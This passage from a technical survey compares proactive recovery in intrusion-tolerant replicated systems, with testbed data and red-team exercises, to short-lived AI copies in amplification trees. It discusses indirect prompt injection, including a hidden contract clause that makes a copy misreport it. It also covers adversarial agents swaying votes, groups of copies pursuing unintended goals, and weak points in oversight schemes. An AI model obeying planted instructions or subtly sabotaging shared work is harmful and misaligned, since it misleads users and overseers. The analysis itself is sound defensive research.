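The published formula is slightly pessimistic because it treats each period as a separate experiment. A replica compromised on Monday is usually still compromised on Tuesday, so the formula can count the same failure several times. The model is also optimistic in assuming that recovery is instantaneous. Platania and colleagues also describe an extension that adds 2k replicas and assumes that each recovery lasts a whole cycle.

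The model is more useful for comparing designs. At a strength of 0.54 and one restoration a day, the simpler approach gives four replicas slightly less than a 50% chance of lasting 30 years. Platania and colleagues find that replicas in a group of four have to be stronger than those in a group of seven, even with several restorations a day, and that using more than ten replicas adds little protection and slows the service.

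All these results assume that replicas fail independently. Platania and colleagues leave common flaws out of the calculation because their compiler can produce so many different versions, though they acknowledge that neither diversity nor recovery protects against flaws such as SQL injection. This omission matters a great deal over 30 years, because even with no other break-ins, a 95% chance of survival would require attacks that work on every replica to occur, on average, no more than about once every 585 years.

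*Enhancing Fault / Intrusion Tolerance through Design and Configuration Diversity* (Stankovic, Bessani and colleagues, 2009) includes the probability of common vulnerabilities in its model. This makes the model more realistic, but somebody also has to estimate that probability.

### When the attack rate is a guess

Operators can choose n and r but can only estimate c. Platania and colleagues suggest using security alerts, bug reports and other historical data, and cite Garcia and colleagues' study of operating systems as an example. But Garcia and colleagues warn that such records lack the exploit rates needed to estimate security. A count of flaws doesn't show how many of them a capable attacker could use against a particular service, or how long that would take.

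An error in this estimate has a large effect because the risk grows roughly as λᶠ⁺¹. If the true rate is three times the estimate, the risk is about nine times as high for f = 1 and 27 times as high for f = 2. Adding replicas therefore lowers the calculated risk but makes it more sensitive to errors in the estimate. In the 30-year example, doubling the rate of compromise lowers the strength from 0.54 to 0.29 and the survival probability from about 90% to 46%.

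*Proactive Resilience Revisited* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) uses analysis and simulation to explore how such systems can resist intrusions and remain available. It states that the guarantees require appropriate assumptions about the fault rate. Running a simulation thousands of times reduces the random error in its results, but not the error from assuming a wrong attack rate.

A constant rate may also be the wrong way to describe an attacker. An attacker who finds a flaw in one replica each year and uses it immediately loses that replica at the next restoration, and so stays within the fault bound. If the attacker saves the flaws instead, they can take two replicas on the same day and exceed the bound, even though the average rate of discovery is the same.

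## Testbed measurements, attack exercises and field use

The probability models depend on how long a recovery takes and how quickly an attacker breaks in. Engineers can measure recovery time in a laboratory. They can study break-in speed by attacking a system on purpose, but these attacks are often quick and easy to notice, whereas Castro and Liskov designed proactive recovery to counter a patient intruder.

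### The cost of recovery in a file service

Castro and Liskov measured their protocol on a file service with four replicas, using workstations with 600 MHz processors and a 100-megabit network. A client ran a benchmark that imitates software development by copying a tree of source files, reading every file and compiling the programs. One version filled most of a 205-megabyte file system, and the other filled most of a gigabyte. These were the longest recoveries:

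| Stage of recovery | Smaller file system | Larger file system |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the log and data to disk | 2.8 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| Rebooting | 30.1 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Checking the data and fetching corrections | 9.3 seconds | 106.8 seconds |
| Everything else | 0.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 42.6 seconds | 143.7 seconds |

Rebooting took most of the recovery time with the smaller file system. With the larger one, most of the time was spent checking the data, because the replica has to examine every page. Castro and Liskov suggest keeping a recent backup on a write-protected disk, so that a recovering replica would need to check only the pages changed since the backup.

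The prototype simulated each reboot by pausing the replica for 30 seconds and then making it read its data from disk again. The LinuxBIOS project, which replaced a computer's built-in start-up software with Linux, had reported a restart in 35 seconds, nearly all of it spent running start-up scripts. Castro and Liskov argued that a suitably configured machine could restart in less than a second, so they also tried a one-second pause. With that shorter pause, the longest recovery with the smaller file system took 13.3 seconds.

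They also timed the whole benchmark:

| File service | Smaller file system | Larger file system |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary server | 332 seconds | 1,782 seconds |
| Four replicas, no recovery | 381 seconds | 2,203 seconds |
| Four replicas, 30-second reboots | 444 seconds | 2,258 seconds |
| Four replicas, one-second reboots | 482 seconds | not tested |

Recovery slowed the replicated service by 16% with the smaller file system and 2% with the larger one. Recoveries began more often in the smaller test, about every 52 seconds rather than every 150, which probably explains much of the difference. With one-second reboots and a window of vulnerability of a minute and a half, a recovery began every 15 seconds and the slowdown was 27%. The slowdown stayed small because the replicas recovered one at a time.

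Replication and recovery together made the smaller benchmark take 34% longer than on a single ordinary server, and the larger one 27% longer. The choice of authentication affected running time much more than recovery did. When Castro and Liskov used public-key signatures instead of message authentication codes for the main protocol messages, the smaller benchmark took twelve times as long, even without recovery.

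These are good measurements of how long recovery takes when nobody is attacking. A replica with badly corrupted data would have to fetch more, and sending most of a gigabyte over that network takes more than a minute, although some of the transfer could overlap with the checking. The schedule for the larger file system left little room for the extra time, because four recoveries of 143.7 seconds would take up 575 of the 600 seconds in the watchdog interval.

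### A firewall with a misbehaving replica

Sousa and colleagues tested their combination of scheduled and reactive recovery on a firewall for critical infrastructure, such as the local network of a power substation. Each of the firewall's four replicas checks every incoming message against the security rules. When two replicas approve a message, the trusted components sign it, and the computers behind the firewall accept only signed messages. A single compromised replica can't get a forbidden message accepted, but it can flood the network.

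The replicas ran in virtual machines, which the trusted components actually shut down and restarted. Across 300 recoveries, the average time was 144.6 seconds and the longest was 146. Copying a clean disk image took about half the time, and starting it took the rest. The firewall's rules don't depend on earlier messages, so a restarted replica has no service data to recover. Sousa and colleagues allowed 150 seconds per recovery. Including the slots reserved for suspected replicas, a full cycle takes 20 minutes, and an attacker has at most 22.5 minutes to compromise two replicas.

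In normal operation, with 5 megabits of legitimate traffic per second, throughput fell by at most 8% during recoveries, to 4.6 megabits per second. The spare replica kept throughput steady even when one replica had crashed and another was recovering.

Sousa and colleagues then attacked the firewall in two ways. A flood of forbidden messages from a machine outside the network had almost no effect up to 50 megabits per second. Above 70 megabits per second, the firewall delivered only about half of the 500 legitimate messages sent each second, and delays rose sharply. Recovery could not help, because the attacker had not compromised any replicas.

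In the other test, a compromised replica began flooding the internal network at 90 megabits per second. With scheduled recovery alone, throughput fell as low as 2.45 megabits per second, and the attack lasted 250 seconds, until the replica was due to recover. With reactive recovery, the other replicas detected and reported its unsigned messages, and the compromised replica's trusted component restarted it at once. Throughput fell to 3.67 megabits per second for one second.

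Reactive recovery worked well against an intruder who revealed himself, since a single unsigned message proves that its sender is faulty. The tests did not include a dormant intruder. The prototype also ran its trusted components on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that they finish on time, so the tests did not show that the design can meet the strict time limits on which its safety depends.

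### Restoring replicas that look compromised

Most intrusions leave weaker evidence than an unsigned message. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes TOLERANCE, a system that estimates the probability that each replica is compromised and restores the replica when that probability passes a threshold.

A controller in a protected part of each machine makes the estimate. It cannot observe whether its replica is healthy, but every minute it receives a count of security alerts, weighted by their priority. It combines this count with the chance that an attacker has broken in since the last reading.

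Suppose a healthy replica has a 10% chance of being compromised each minute, and the controller receives an alert count that is five times as likely from a compromised replica as from a healthy one. The odds of compromise rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%. During the next minute, the chance of a new break-in raises the probability to 42%. A second such count then raises it to 78%.

The threshold depends on the relative penalties for waiting and restoring. In the experiments, each minute that a compromised replica stayed in service carried a penalty of two units, and each recovery carried a penalty of one. Hammar and Stadler prove that a threshold rule gives the lowest average penalty under certain conditions, mainly that high alert counts are more likely during an intrusion. The design can also require a recovery at fixed intervals, regardless of alerts. The threshold rises as that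 recovery approaches, because recovering early then brings less benefit. A separate controller adds machines when too few healthy ones remain.

The testbed had 13 servers and ten kinds of replica, each with at least one deliberate weakness, such as a weak password or a published software flaw. The attacker first scanned the network, then guessed passwords, attacked a known flaw, or did both. After breaking in, the attacker chose at random whether to follow the protocol, stay silent or send random messages. Snort, an intrusion detection program, supplied the alerts while simulated users generated harmless traffic. Each recovery replaced the compromised replica with one of the ten kinds, chosen at random.

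Hammar and Stadler compared TOLERANCE with recovery at fixed intervals. The following results are for systems that started with three replicas:

| Recovery policy | Time within the fault bound | Average delay before recovery | Recoveries per replica per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 minutes | 5.4 |
| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes | 3.9 |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes | 2.4 |
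| Never | 8% | no recovery | 0 |

TOLERANCE restored compromised replicas four to six times sooner, but it also carried out more recoveries. The extra recoveries do not explain the whole advantage, because TOLERANCE was still faster than a policy that restored replicas every five minutes, and it used fewer recoveries than that policy. The difference in availability almost disappeared when the system started with nine replicas. TOLERANCE stayed within the fault bound practically all the time, compared with 99% of the time for recovery every 15 minutes and 98% for recovery every 25 minutes.

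The experiment assumed a 10% chance of compromise per minute, so a replica was compromised after about ten minutes on average. At that rate, moderately suspicious alerts justify a recovery. If an attacker needed about a year to compromise a replica, the two alert readings in the earlier example would raise the probability of compromise only to about 0.006%. The controller would then need much stronger evidence, or it would have to restore many healthy replicas to catch one intruder.

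### Coordinating recoveries

Hammar and Stadler assume that compromises are independent, so what happens to one replica gives another replica's controller no useful information. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) drops this assumption. In its simulations, each replica has a 5% chance of failing at each step, plus five percentage points for every failed replica linked to it. On the testbed, replicas are linked if they run the same software version, so a replica that shares its version with two failed ones has a 15% chance of failing.

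The controllers also need to coordinate, because restoring too many replicas at once can interrupt the service. Ten replicas give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of restoring and waiting. To avoid comparing them all, Hammar and Li have the controllers decide in turn. Each controller simulates the results of restoring its replica and of waiting, given the decisions already made, so ten controllers evaluate only 20 options in total. In large systems, the controllers decide at the same time, and a neural network predicts what the others will do.

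The testbed used 30-second steps. With ten replicas, the controllers that decided in turn restored a failed replica after 1.3 steps on average, compared with 15.1 steps for a policy that restored each replica every 20 steps. With 50 replicas, the version that decided in parallel reduced a combined measure of unrepaired failures, unnecessary recoveries and service interruptions by up to 45% compared with fixed schedules.

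Poor predictions can cancel the benefit. In one simulation with 70 replicas, each controller assumed that the others would restore a replica only when its probability of failure exceeded 90%. Costs were 43% higher than if all the controllers had followed that rule.

The 2026 work supports the earlier finding that reacting to alerts can work better than a fixed schedule, and extends it to replicas that tend to fail together. But it models only mild dependence, in which one failed replica raises another's chance of failure from 5% to 10% per step. An attack on a common flaw could compromise both almost at once. Hammar and Li emulated the failures, so no intruder was adapting to the recovery policy. They also did not show that their method outperforms TOLERANCE, because they compared it with a fixed 90% threshold instead of the thresholds TOLERANCE calculates.

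### An intruder who avoids the sensors

Alert-based recovery can do worse than a schedule against an intruder who causes no alerts, because the controller treats the silence as evidence that the replica is healthy. Suppose the model considers a quiet minute half as likely on a compromised replica as on a healthy one. Each minute, the 10% chance of a new break-in raises the estimated odds of compromise, and the lack of alerts then halves them. Ignoring crashes and software updates, the odds o settle where the two effects balance:

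o = ½ × (o + 0.1)/0.9, and therefore o = 0.125.

This corresponds to a probability of 11%. If the threshold is higher, the controller never restores the replica, however long the intruder has been there.

A controller would do better if its model reflected that its sensors were useless. A lack of alerts would not lower its estimated probability of a break-in, which would rise each minute because more time had passed in which one could have occurred. At a 10% chance per minute, the estimate would pass 50% after seven minutes. The controller would then follow a schedule, with an interval that depended on the assumed attack rate. If the assumed average time to a break-in were a year, the estimate would take more than eight months to reach 50%.

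This makes compulsory recovery essential against a quiet intruder. Hammar and Stadler state that compulsory recovery guarantees TOLERANCE never takes longer to recover a replica than current systems do, but this holds only if the interval between compulsory recoveries is no longer than the fixed schedule's. Their experiments did not test this protection, because TOLERANCE achieved the same results without compulsory recovery. The attacks always produced enough alerts for the controllers to act on. Hammar and Li's model has no compulsory recovery.

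An attacker can also trigger false alerts that make the controllers restore healthy replicas. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge this weakness and propose using game theory to study how an attacker might exploit the recovery policy. Each TOLERANCE controller relies on alerts from its own machine, so the system has no equivalent of the f + 1 reports that Sousa and colleagues require. Limiting simultaneous recoveries would keep the service running, but false alerts could still delay the recovery of a compromised replica.

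### Spire and the Sandia red team

Hammar and Stadler's attacks followed fixed steps, but a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf, can change its approach when something fails. Such a team has attacked Spire, a control system for electric power grids.

Grid operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to collect readings from equipment and send it commands. *Network-Attack-Resilient Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Tantillo and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that spreads this work across three or more active sites, so that control can continue when a network attack cuts one off. According to a University of Pittsburgh presentation, Spire combines Byzantine-fault-tolerant replication with diverse replicas and proactive recovery.

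Power Magazine reported on a 12-day experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in April 2017. A team from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a conventional control system that followed US government security guidance. The team defeated the conventional system within a couple of hours by gaining direct access to a programmable logic controller, a small computer that operates field equipment.

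According to the University of Pittsburgh presentation, the exercise validated Spire. Johns Hopkins University's *Spire* project page reports that a later version for substations also withstood a Sandia attack at the same laboratory. Both assessments come from Spire's developers, but the attackers quickly defeated the conventional system, which suggests that they were capable.

The comparison provides little evidence about recovery. The attackers reached the conventional system's field equipment directly, and restoring the control servers on a schedule would not have blocked that route. Spire connects to field equipment through its own proxies, and its replication, diversity and network design could each have stopped other attacks. The developers' claims are about Spire as a whole. An exercise would show that recovery made the difference only if the attackers took over one replica, lost it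 at a scheduled restoration and then failed to take over enough others in time.

*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes the red-team experiment and a 2018 test deployment at a Hawaiian Electric power plant. The lessons from the two projects include building the system around a real application, preparing it for a hostile environment and making sure that the protocol's assumptions hold there. The paper also discusses the cultural difficulties of bringing academic research into the power industry. Such a deployment can show whether operators are able to install and run the system, but testing its resistance requires an attack.

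A project under SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, also combined Spire with machine-learning sensors. It assessed the combined defences by how far a Sandia red team could interfere with the exchange of control data. Even a good result would not show how much scheduled recovery had contributed.

Short exercises also provide little evidence about rare attacks. Suppose that Spire had faced the red team for all 12 days in 2017 without a single successful attack. If successful attacks occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in 12 days is 5% when the rate is one every four days:

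e^(−12/4) = 0.05.

The exercise would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one every four days. In the earlier 30-year example, attacks that work on every replica could occur no more than about once every 585 years. A day of red-team work is probably equivalent to many days of ordinary exposure, but nobody can say precisely how many.

To test recovery against a patient attacker, the organisers would have to give a red team months to prepare, let it keep what it learned from each break-in, and record how many replicas it controlled at the same time.

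## The theoretical case for short-lived AI copies in recursive oversight

Proactive recovery protects against an attacker who compromises machines gradually and keeps control of them. Short-lived AI copies seem to prevent an attacker from keeping control, because each copy in an amplification tree ends after answering one small question, and the next starts with a fresh context containing only its instructions and current input. Anything that misled the first copy disappears with it, unless the copy passes it on in its answer.

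### A copy that keeps nothing

An ordinary AI agent shows what this arrangement avoids. The agent works through a long task by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email program, and adds each result to its context, the text it reads before every decision. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Once the agent has opened the page, it reads the instruction again at every later step. Suppose each reading carries an independent 5% chance that the agent obeys. Over 20 readings, the chance that it obeys at least once is

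1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A copy that reads the page once, answers and ends gives the attacker a single 5% chance.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that early injections do succeed more often, 61% of the time when the instruction entered at the first step of a four-step task and 6% when it entered at the third. Its remedy resembles an amplification tree. A main agent gives each tool call to a worker with its own context, workers can create further workers, and each worker passes back up only values in a fixed format. This isolation alone held the attack success rate to 2.19%.

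Short lives also hinder slower attacks. An attacker cannot wear a copy down over a long conversation if the copy ends after one answer. A copy that begins to behave badly by chance has no later turn in which to build on that behavior. If a call takes 20 seconds, an attack on that copy has only 20 seconds to work.

### Copies beside replicas

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) already makes part of the comparison with replicated services. It applies fault-tolerance theory to language models by having several copies carry out each step and vote. It treats a wrong answer as a crash fault, in which a machine stops, and therefore uses 2f + 1 copies instead of 3f + 1. But a confident wrong answer isn't a crash fault, because the copy that returns it hasn't stopped. Using 2f + 1 copies is still sufficient if one trusted program sends every copy the same question and counts the replies, because a simple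 majority is then enough, as in Schneider's scheme.

The table extends the comparison to recovery. This pairing is an analogy drawn from the two designs, not a published result.

| Proactively recovered replica | Short-lived AI copy | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| A reboot, started by a hardware timer | A fresh context for every call | Ordinary software usually starts the calls, and an attacker might reach it |
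| Trusted code in read-only memory | Fixed weights and a fixed prompt | A digest can show that nobody changed the weights, but not that they were sound to begin with |
| State transfer, checked against f + 1 matching replies | Messages that bring the question in and take the answer out | The copy usually has nothing to check a message against |
| The window of vulnerability | The length of one call | An answer lasts as long as anything that uses it |
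| At least 3f + 1 replicas and a certificate for every result | Often one copy per subquestion | One copy can't outvote its own mistake |

The second row rests on a large assumption, that the model's original weights are sound. Programmers can read and correct a file service's code, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out a harmful habit left by training. If there is such a habit, every fresh copy will start with it.

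*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and concludes that classical Byzantine guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because the agents' outputs vary from run to run and the compromised share can grow as one agent infects another. The variation matters less for small questions. Two copies can both answer yes when asked whether a clause allows early termination, even though their summaries of the whole contract would not match word for word.

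Infection is harder to deal with. A misled copy can repeat the harmful text in its answer, which the next copy then receives as input. Restarting between the two calls doesn't stop the text from spreading.

### An attack that fits inside one call

Frequent restarts protect only against attacks that take longer than the time between restarts. A planted instruction takes effect during the same call in which the AI copy reads it, so shortening calls doesn't keep it out.

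Suppose a person uses an amplification tree to check a 500-page contract, and one clause contains a hidden instruction to report the clause as standard. The copy that reads the clause obeys, returns "standard" and ends. Its successor is clean, but the false answer is now in the context of the copy that asked the question, and no one else has looked at the clause. In a replicated service, the other replicas would have masked the false reply by outvoting it. With only one copy per question, there are no other answers to outvote the false one, however often the copy restarts.

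The answers in an amplification tree don't expire, unlike the messages between Castro and Liskov's replicas. If the copy at the bottom lives for 20 seconds and the process at the top runs for two hours, a false answer in the first minute can influence the top for nearly the whole run. The protocols for participants who speak only once had the same problem and needed several conditions besides a short life to deal with it.

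### A thousand calls

The obvious remedy is to ask several copies and take a vote. Consider a tree of 1,000 calls in which each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the final result. With one copy per call, all 1,000 answers are right with a probability of only

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004.

With three copies per call, a majority vote fails only if at least two of them err:

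3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

Over 1,000 calls, the chance of at least one failure is then about 26%. With five copies per call it is about 1%.

Now suppose that 0.1% of the calls, one in a thousand, trigger a common flaw and every copy gives the same wrong answer. The vote in those calls is unanimous and wrong. The chance that the tree contains at least one such call is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

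| Copies per call | Copies run in total | Chance of failure, independent errors only | Chance of failure with the common flaw added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1% | 64% |
| 7 | 7,000 | 0.03% | 63% |

Adding more votes cannot bring the failure rate below 63%. To reduce the common flaw's share to 1%, only one call in 100,000 could trigger it. These rates are invented, and the example is pessimistic in assuming that any error spoils the result, since a real tree might catch some errors higher up. But the example also treats the triggering calls as accidents, and an attacker who knows of a triggering input can write it into the contract rather than wait for one call in a thousand.

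The difference between the two kinds of error is easy to overlook when the copies run separately. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, suggests making a medical analysis more reliable by having three instances of the same language model examine a patient's symptoms independently. That would catch an occasional slip, but if the model has learned a false link between a symptom and a disease, all three instances will probably repeat it.

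Christiano treats two kinds of error as separate problems. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce random failures, and security amplification is meant to make it harder to find inputs that cause failure.

### Voting among three agents

Amplification creates the need for better reliability. If an answer depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, about 10% of the answers will be bad. Another round of amplification multiplies the rate again, so even a tiny initial error rate can approach 100% after enough rounds.

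Christiano models failure severely. With probability 1 − ε, an agent is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users want. With probability ε, it is an adversary. The task is to combine several such agents into a group that fails much less often than ε. His procedure for a single decision works as follows:

1. Draw three agents independently.
2. Let them discuss the question, after which each proposes an action.
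3. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Two or more of the agents are adversaries with a probability of about 3ε², and the group is then lost. Exactly one is an adversary with a probability of about 3ε. If the group chose at random in that case, it would take the adversary's proposal a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be ε. The procedure helps only if the two aligned agents can recognise good proposals more often than chance would allow. Writing q for the probability that a lone adversary gets its way, the group fails with a probability of roughly

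3εq + 3ε².

If the aligned agents always recognise a bad proposal, q is zero and the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². A 1% error rate becomes 0.03%, the same as in the three-way majority vote.

Christiano regards this as the best case. He expects aligned agents to recognise one another imperfectly, in which case the failure rate falls only by a constant factor. With q at 10%, for example, a 1% failure rate falls to 0.32%. Three such groups could then vote by the same method, lowering the rate to about 0.10%, but this would require running nine agents instead of one.

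Voting also has to lower the error rate by more than amplification raises it. Suppose each round builds each answer from ten decisions, which raises the error rate from ε to about 10ε, and three complete answers then go to a vote with perfect recognition. The new rate is about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε was below 1 in 300, so the method improves only models that are already reliable. A starting rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and the vote cuts it to 0.03%. A starting rate of 1% rises to 9.6%, and the vote cuts it only to 2.6%, so each cycle increases the error rate.

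Voting also reduces ability somewhat, because agents that spend time criticising proposals have less left to think about their own. Christiano hoped that, for the same change in reliability, amplification would add more ability than voting took away. He thought this quite plausible but not certain.

Ordinary redundant computing relies on every working machine producing the same correct result, but an open question may have many acceptable answers. Christiano's example is an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and if they can't tell which ones are good, no voting scheme brings the error rate below 1%.

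The agents must also be roughly equal in ability. Two well-meaning people who deliberate with a far more capable adversary may end up agreeing with it. Even if they reject its worst proposal, it can support the weaker of their own two proposals. At least one of the three agents is an adversary about 3ε of the time, so the vote can make such subtle interference more frequent than with a single agent.

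### When a task takes many steps

Most useful work takes a series of decisions, and voting on each one separately can fail even if all three agents start out aligned. Suppose they are planning a piece of software and each proposes a first step that belongs to a different design. The group can follow only one, and from then on only the agent that proposed it knows what the step was for. If that agent later fails, the other two can't take over, so the group is as fragile as a single agent.

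Christiano's solution requires the agents to develop a shared private state, where "private state" means whatever an agent keeps in mind between actions, such as a plan and the reasons for it. They must merge their three plans into one that each agent understands well enough to continue alone. He adds that it would also be enough for any two agents to reach such a consensus, as long as the third could judge between them if one failed.

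State-machine replication avoids this problem because any working replica can continue from where another stopped. AI agents would have to use discussion to do the same, and an agent may not be able to put its plan into words that the others can use.

A shared plan is also carried state, meaning that it outlives a copy and reaches later ones. If an adversary works a harmful element into the plan at step two, using new copies at each step does not remove it. Comparing digests could confirm that all three agents hold the same plan, but not that the plan is sound. For long tasks, the copies can be stateless only if the state is kept elsewhere, and wherever it is kept then needs protecting.

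### Breaking up the input

Voting works only if copies fail by chance. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group made up of copies of himself. Once in a million days, one of them might turn against the group for no particular reason, and the others could outvote it. But if a clever argument persuades him to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. He calls any situation that reliably has this effect an attack.

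Security amplification aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. Each round of amplification should multiply that difficulty, not just add to it, so that a practical number of rounds can make the system very secure. The starting system must already be fairly secure. If random inputs often make it fail, he thinks the case is probably hopeless.

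His proposed method, meta-execution, prevents any single copy from seeing the whole input. The copies work on messages, each consisting of a short text with pointers to other messages or to other copies. A copy can read the text of a message but not what lies behind a pointer. It can then do one of four things:

- open a pointer;
- start another copy;
- send a question to a copy and read the reply;
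- finish by giving an answer.

Messages never change once a copy has written them. Each copy has a limited budget of operations and must give part of it away when it asks for help.

To show how this could help, Christiano supposes that a model fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, the first copy to receive a sentence with this phrase learns only that the sentence is a list of words. Each word is represented by a pointer to another copy, which has seen that one word and can answer questions about it. Other copies use those answers to work out that the sentence denies something about a person, and that the denial concerns a current activity. The group may arrive at the meaning without any copy reading the three words together.

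The attacker would then have to find an input that leads the copies to write the phrase themselves. Christiano suggests having the copies vary their wording at random to make this harder. If the phrase still occasionally came up by accident, reliability amplification could handle it as a random failure.

Splitting up sentences does not protect against an argument that is wrong but very persuasive, because some copy must eventually judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano proposes judging the reasoning in outline. A copy would see that an earlier copy accepted a conclusion from two premises, and ask whether such steps should convince anyone. An argument could defeat this defence if it remained convincing when a copy reviewed the first evaluation, and again when another copy reviewed that review. Attacking the system would then be no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds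 of amplification followed. Christiano had trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument with this property, but he did not prove that none exists.

He presented this as a plausible direction and considered it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all. He later added a note to the proposal, writing that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly could not work. He didn't explain in the note what changed his mind.

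### How simple the pieces must be

*universality and security amplification* sets out more precisely what the approach needs. Large questions must break down into simpler ones, and the simplest must be too simple to contain an attack. Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q if asked to pick a question at random. He imagines mixing several methods of picking. Half the time, he first picks some other question and then takes one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it.

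This definition explains why subquestions can be simpler. "When did this event happen?" could come up while someone investigates whether the event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Each possible parent question Qᵢ adds to the probability of the subquestion Q′:

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than each of its parents if no parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their total probability. With N = 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion must omit about five bits (log₂ 32) about which parent it came from. If a copy can guess the original question from its subquestion, the original has not been broken down enough.

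Whether the smallest questions are safe is partly an empirical matter. Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but very uncomfortable assuming the same of 10³⁰. He estimated that ten people each producing a question every 30 seconds could generate about two million in a year. He suspected that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling.

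These figures are Christiano's intuitions, and he says that his definition of complexity cannot be the right one. They also describe a human overseer. A language model trained to imitate that person may fail on inputs the person would handle correctly, and an attacker can search for such inputs automatically. Christiano therefore claims only that security amplification removes weaknesses that come from the human, and says that weaknesses introduced by the learning process need a separate solution.

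### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A group of copies can do harm even if no copy is ever attacked. Christiano gives an example in which one copy works out what the user wants and another works out which behaviour best achieves it. Each question is reasonable, but together the copies have started to pursue a goal without checking with the user, which nobody intended. He also worries that some ideas could spread through the group simply because they are good at spreading, and end up steering its work. He thinks that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups could probably solve this problem, but he calls the matter complicated and confusing.

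In software security, an attacker who can't insert his own code can sometimes chain together harmless fragments of the program already in memory. Similarly, an attacker might arrange an input so that the copies' correct small answers combine into a harmful large one. Limiting what each copy sees protects that copy, but also makes it less likely that any copy will notice the pattern.

Breaking tasks down also sacrifices some abilities. A person may translate French well without being able to explain how, so the skill doesn't divide into steps. If no copy is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French at all and have to rely on a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes the system could learn to consult outside experts safely. No one knows whether a large enough group of these limited copies could solve arbitrarily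 hard problems.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this kind of doubt in a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. He questioned what copies that run for at most a day could learn. More generally, he complained that Christiano's answers to separate objections seemed to need different versions of the scheme, and that he could see no single concrete version that would meet all the objections. The complaint also applies to the security argument, because smaller questions make each copy safer but make it harder for the group to do the work.

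### What outlives the copies

An attacker remembers what he has tried, while a fresh copy remembers nothing. Suppose a planted instruction works on 2% of the copies that read it. An attacker who can try 100 times succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

A defender who recognised the instruction at the first attempt could block the other 99. If a copy recognises it and then ends, that knowledge is lost unless the copy leaves a record. Castro suggested keeping such a record for replicas by logging what recovery had to repair. A record that later copies read is useful because it carries information past the restart, but this also makes it dangerous, since an attacker who can write to it reaches every copy that reads it.

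Starting a fresh copy does not undo effects outside the system. If a copy sends a payment before it ends, replacing the copy does not return the money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews recovery systems for agents and finds that none removes the need to deal with effects already released to outside services. One of these systems, Planarian, records an action that would reverse each remote change, but this works only if that action exists and succeeds. The review also reports that the same intervention can rescue some runs and disrupt others, much as a careless recovery could damage a healthy replica.

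The process at the root of the tree may also live much longer than the copies below it. It has to keep the original question, select the next one and combine all the answers, and in Wen and colleagues' design the main agent lasts for the whole task. Operators could restart the root on a schedule, but they would need a trustworthy record of its work to restore it, just as a recovering replica needs correct data from the other replicas. There is little evidence on how well this would work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found no work in that field reporting how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much information it loses or what resources it requires.

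Distillation is a more fundamental problem because it changes the known-good state itself. A replica's messages to the others cannot alter the code in read-only memory, but the tree's answers are used to train the weights from which every copy in the next round starts. A false answer that gets through the vote can therefore affect all later copies.

The harm depends on the type of error and the training method. A model that learns by imitation may reproduce random mistakes about as often as they appear in its data. Training by reward can be less sensitive to errors. Christiano points out that an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the average reward by only 0.01, so the model should still learn to avoid very bad actions.

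Neither method helps when the tree is wrong in the same way every time. If it always accepts a certain kind of dangerous clause, the training data are consistent on that point and the new model learns to accept it too. Each fresh copy then starts with the error in its weights. The developers could go back to older weights, but somebody would first have to notice the problem.

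## Laboratory experiments: what a fresh AI copy removes and what it inherits

A fresh context helps an AI copy only if a used one does harm. Laboratory experiments suggest that it often does, because many models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. But a fresh start clears only the context, so the next copy still inherits any false entry in a memory store and any flaw the model learned in training.

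### How errors build up within one context

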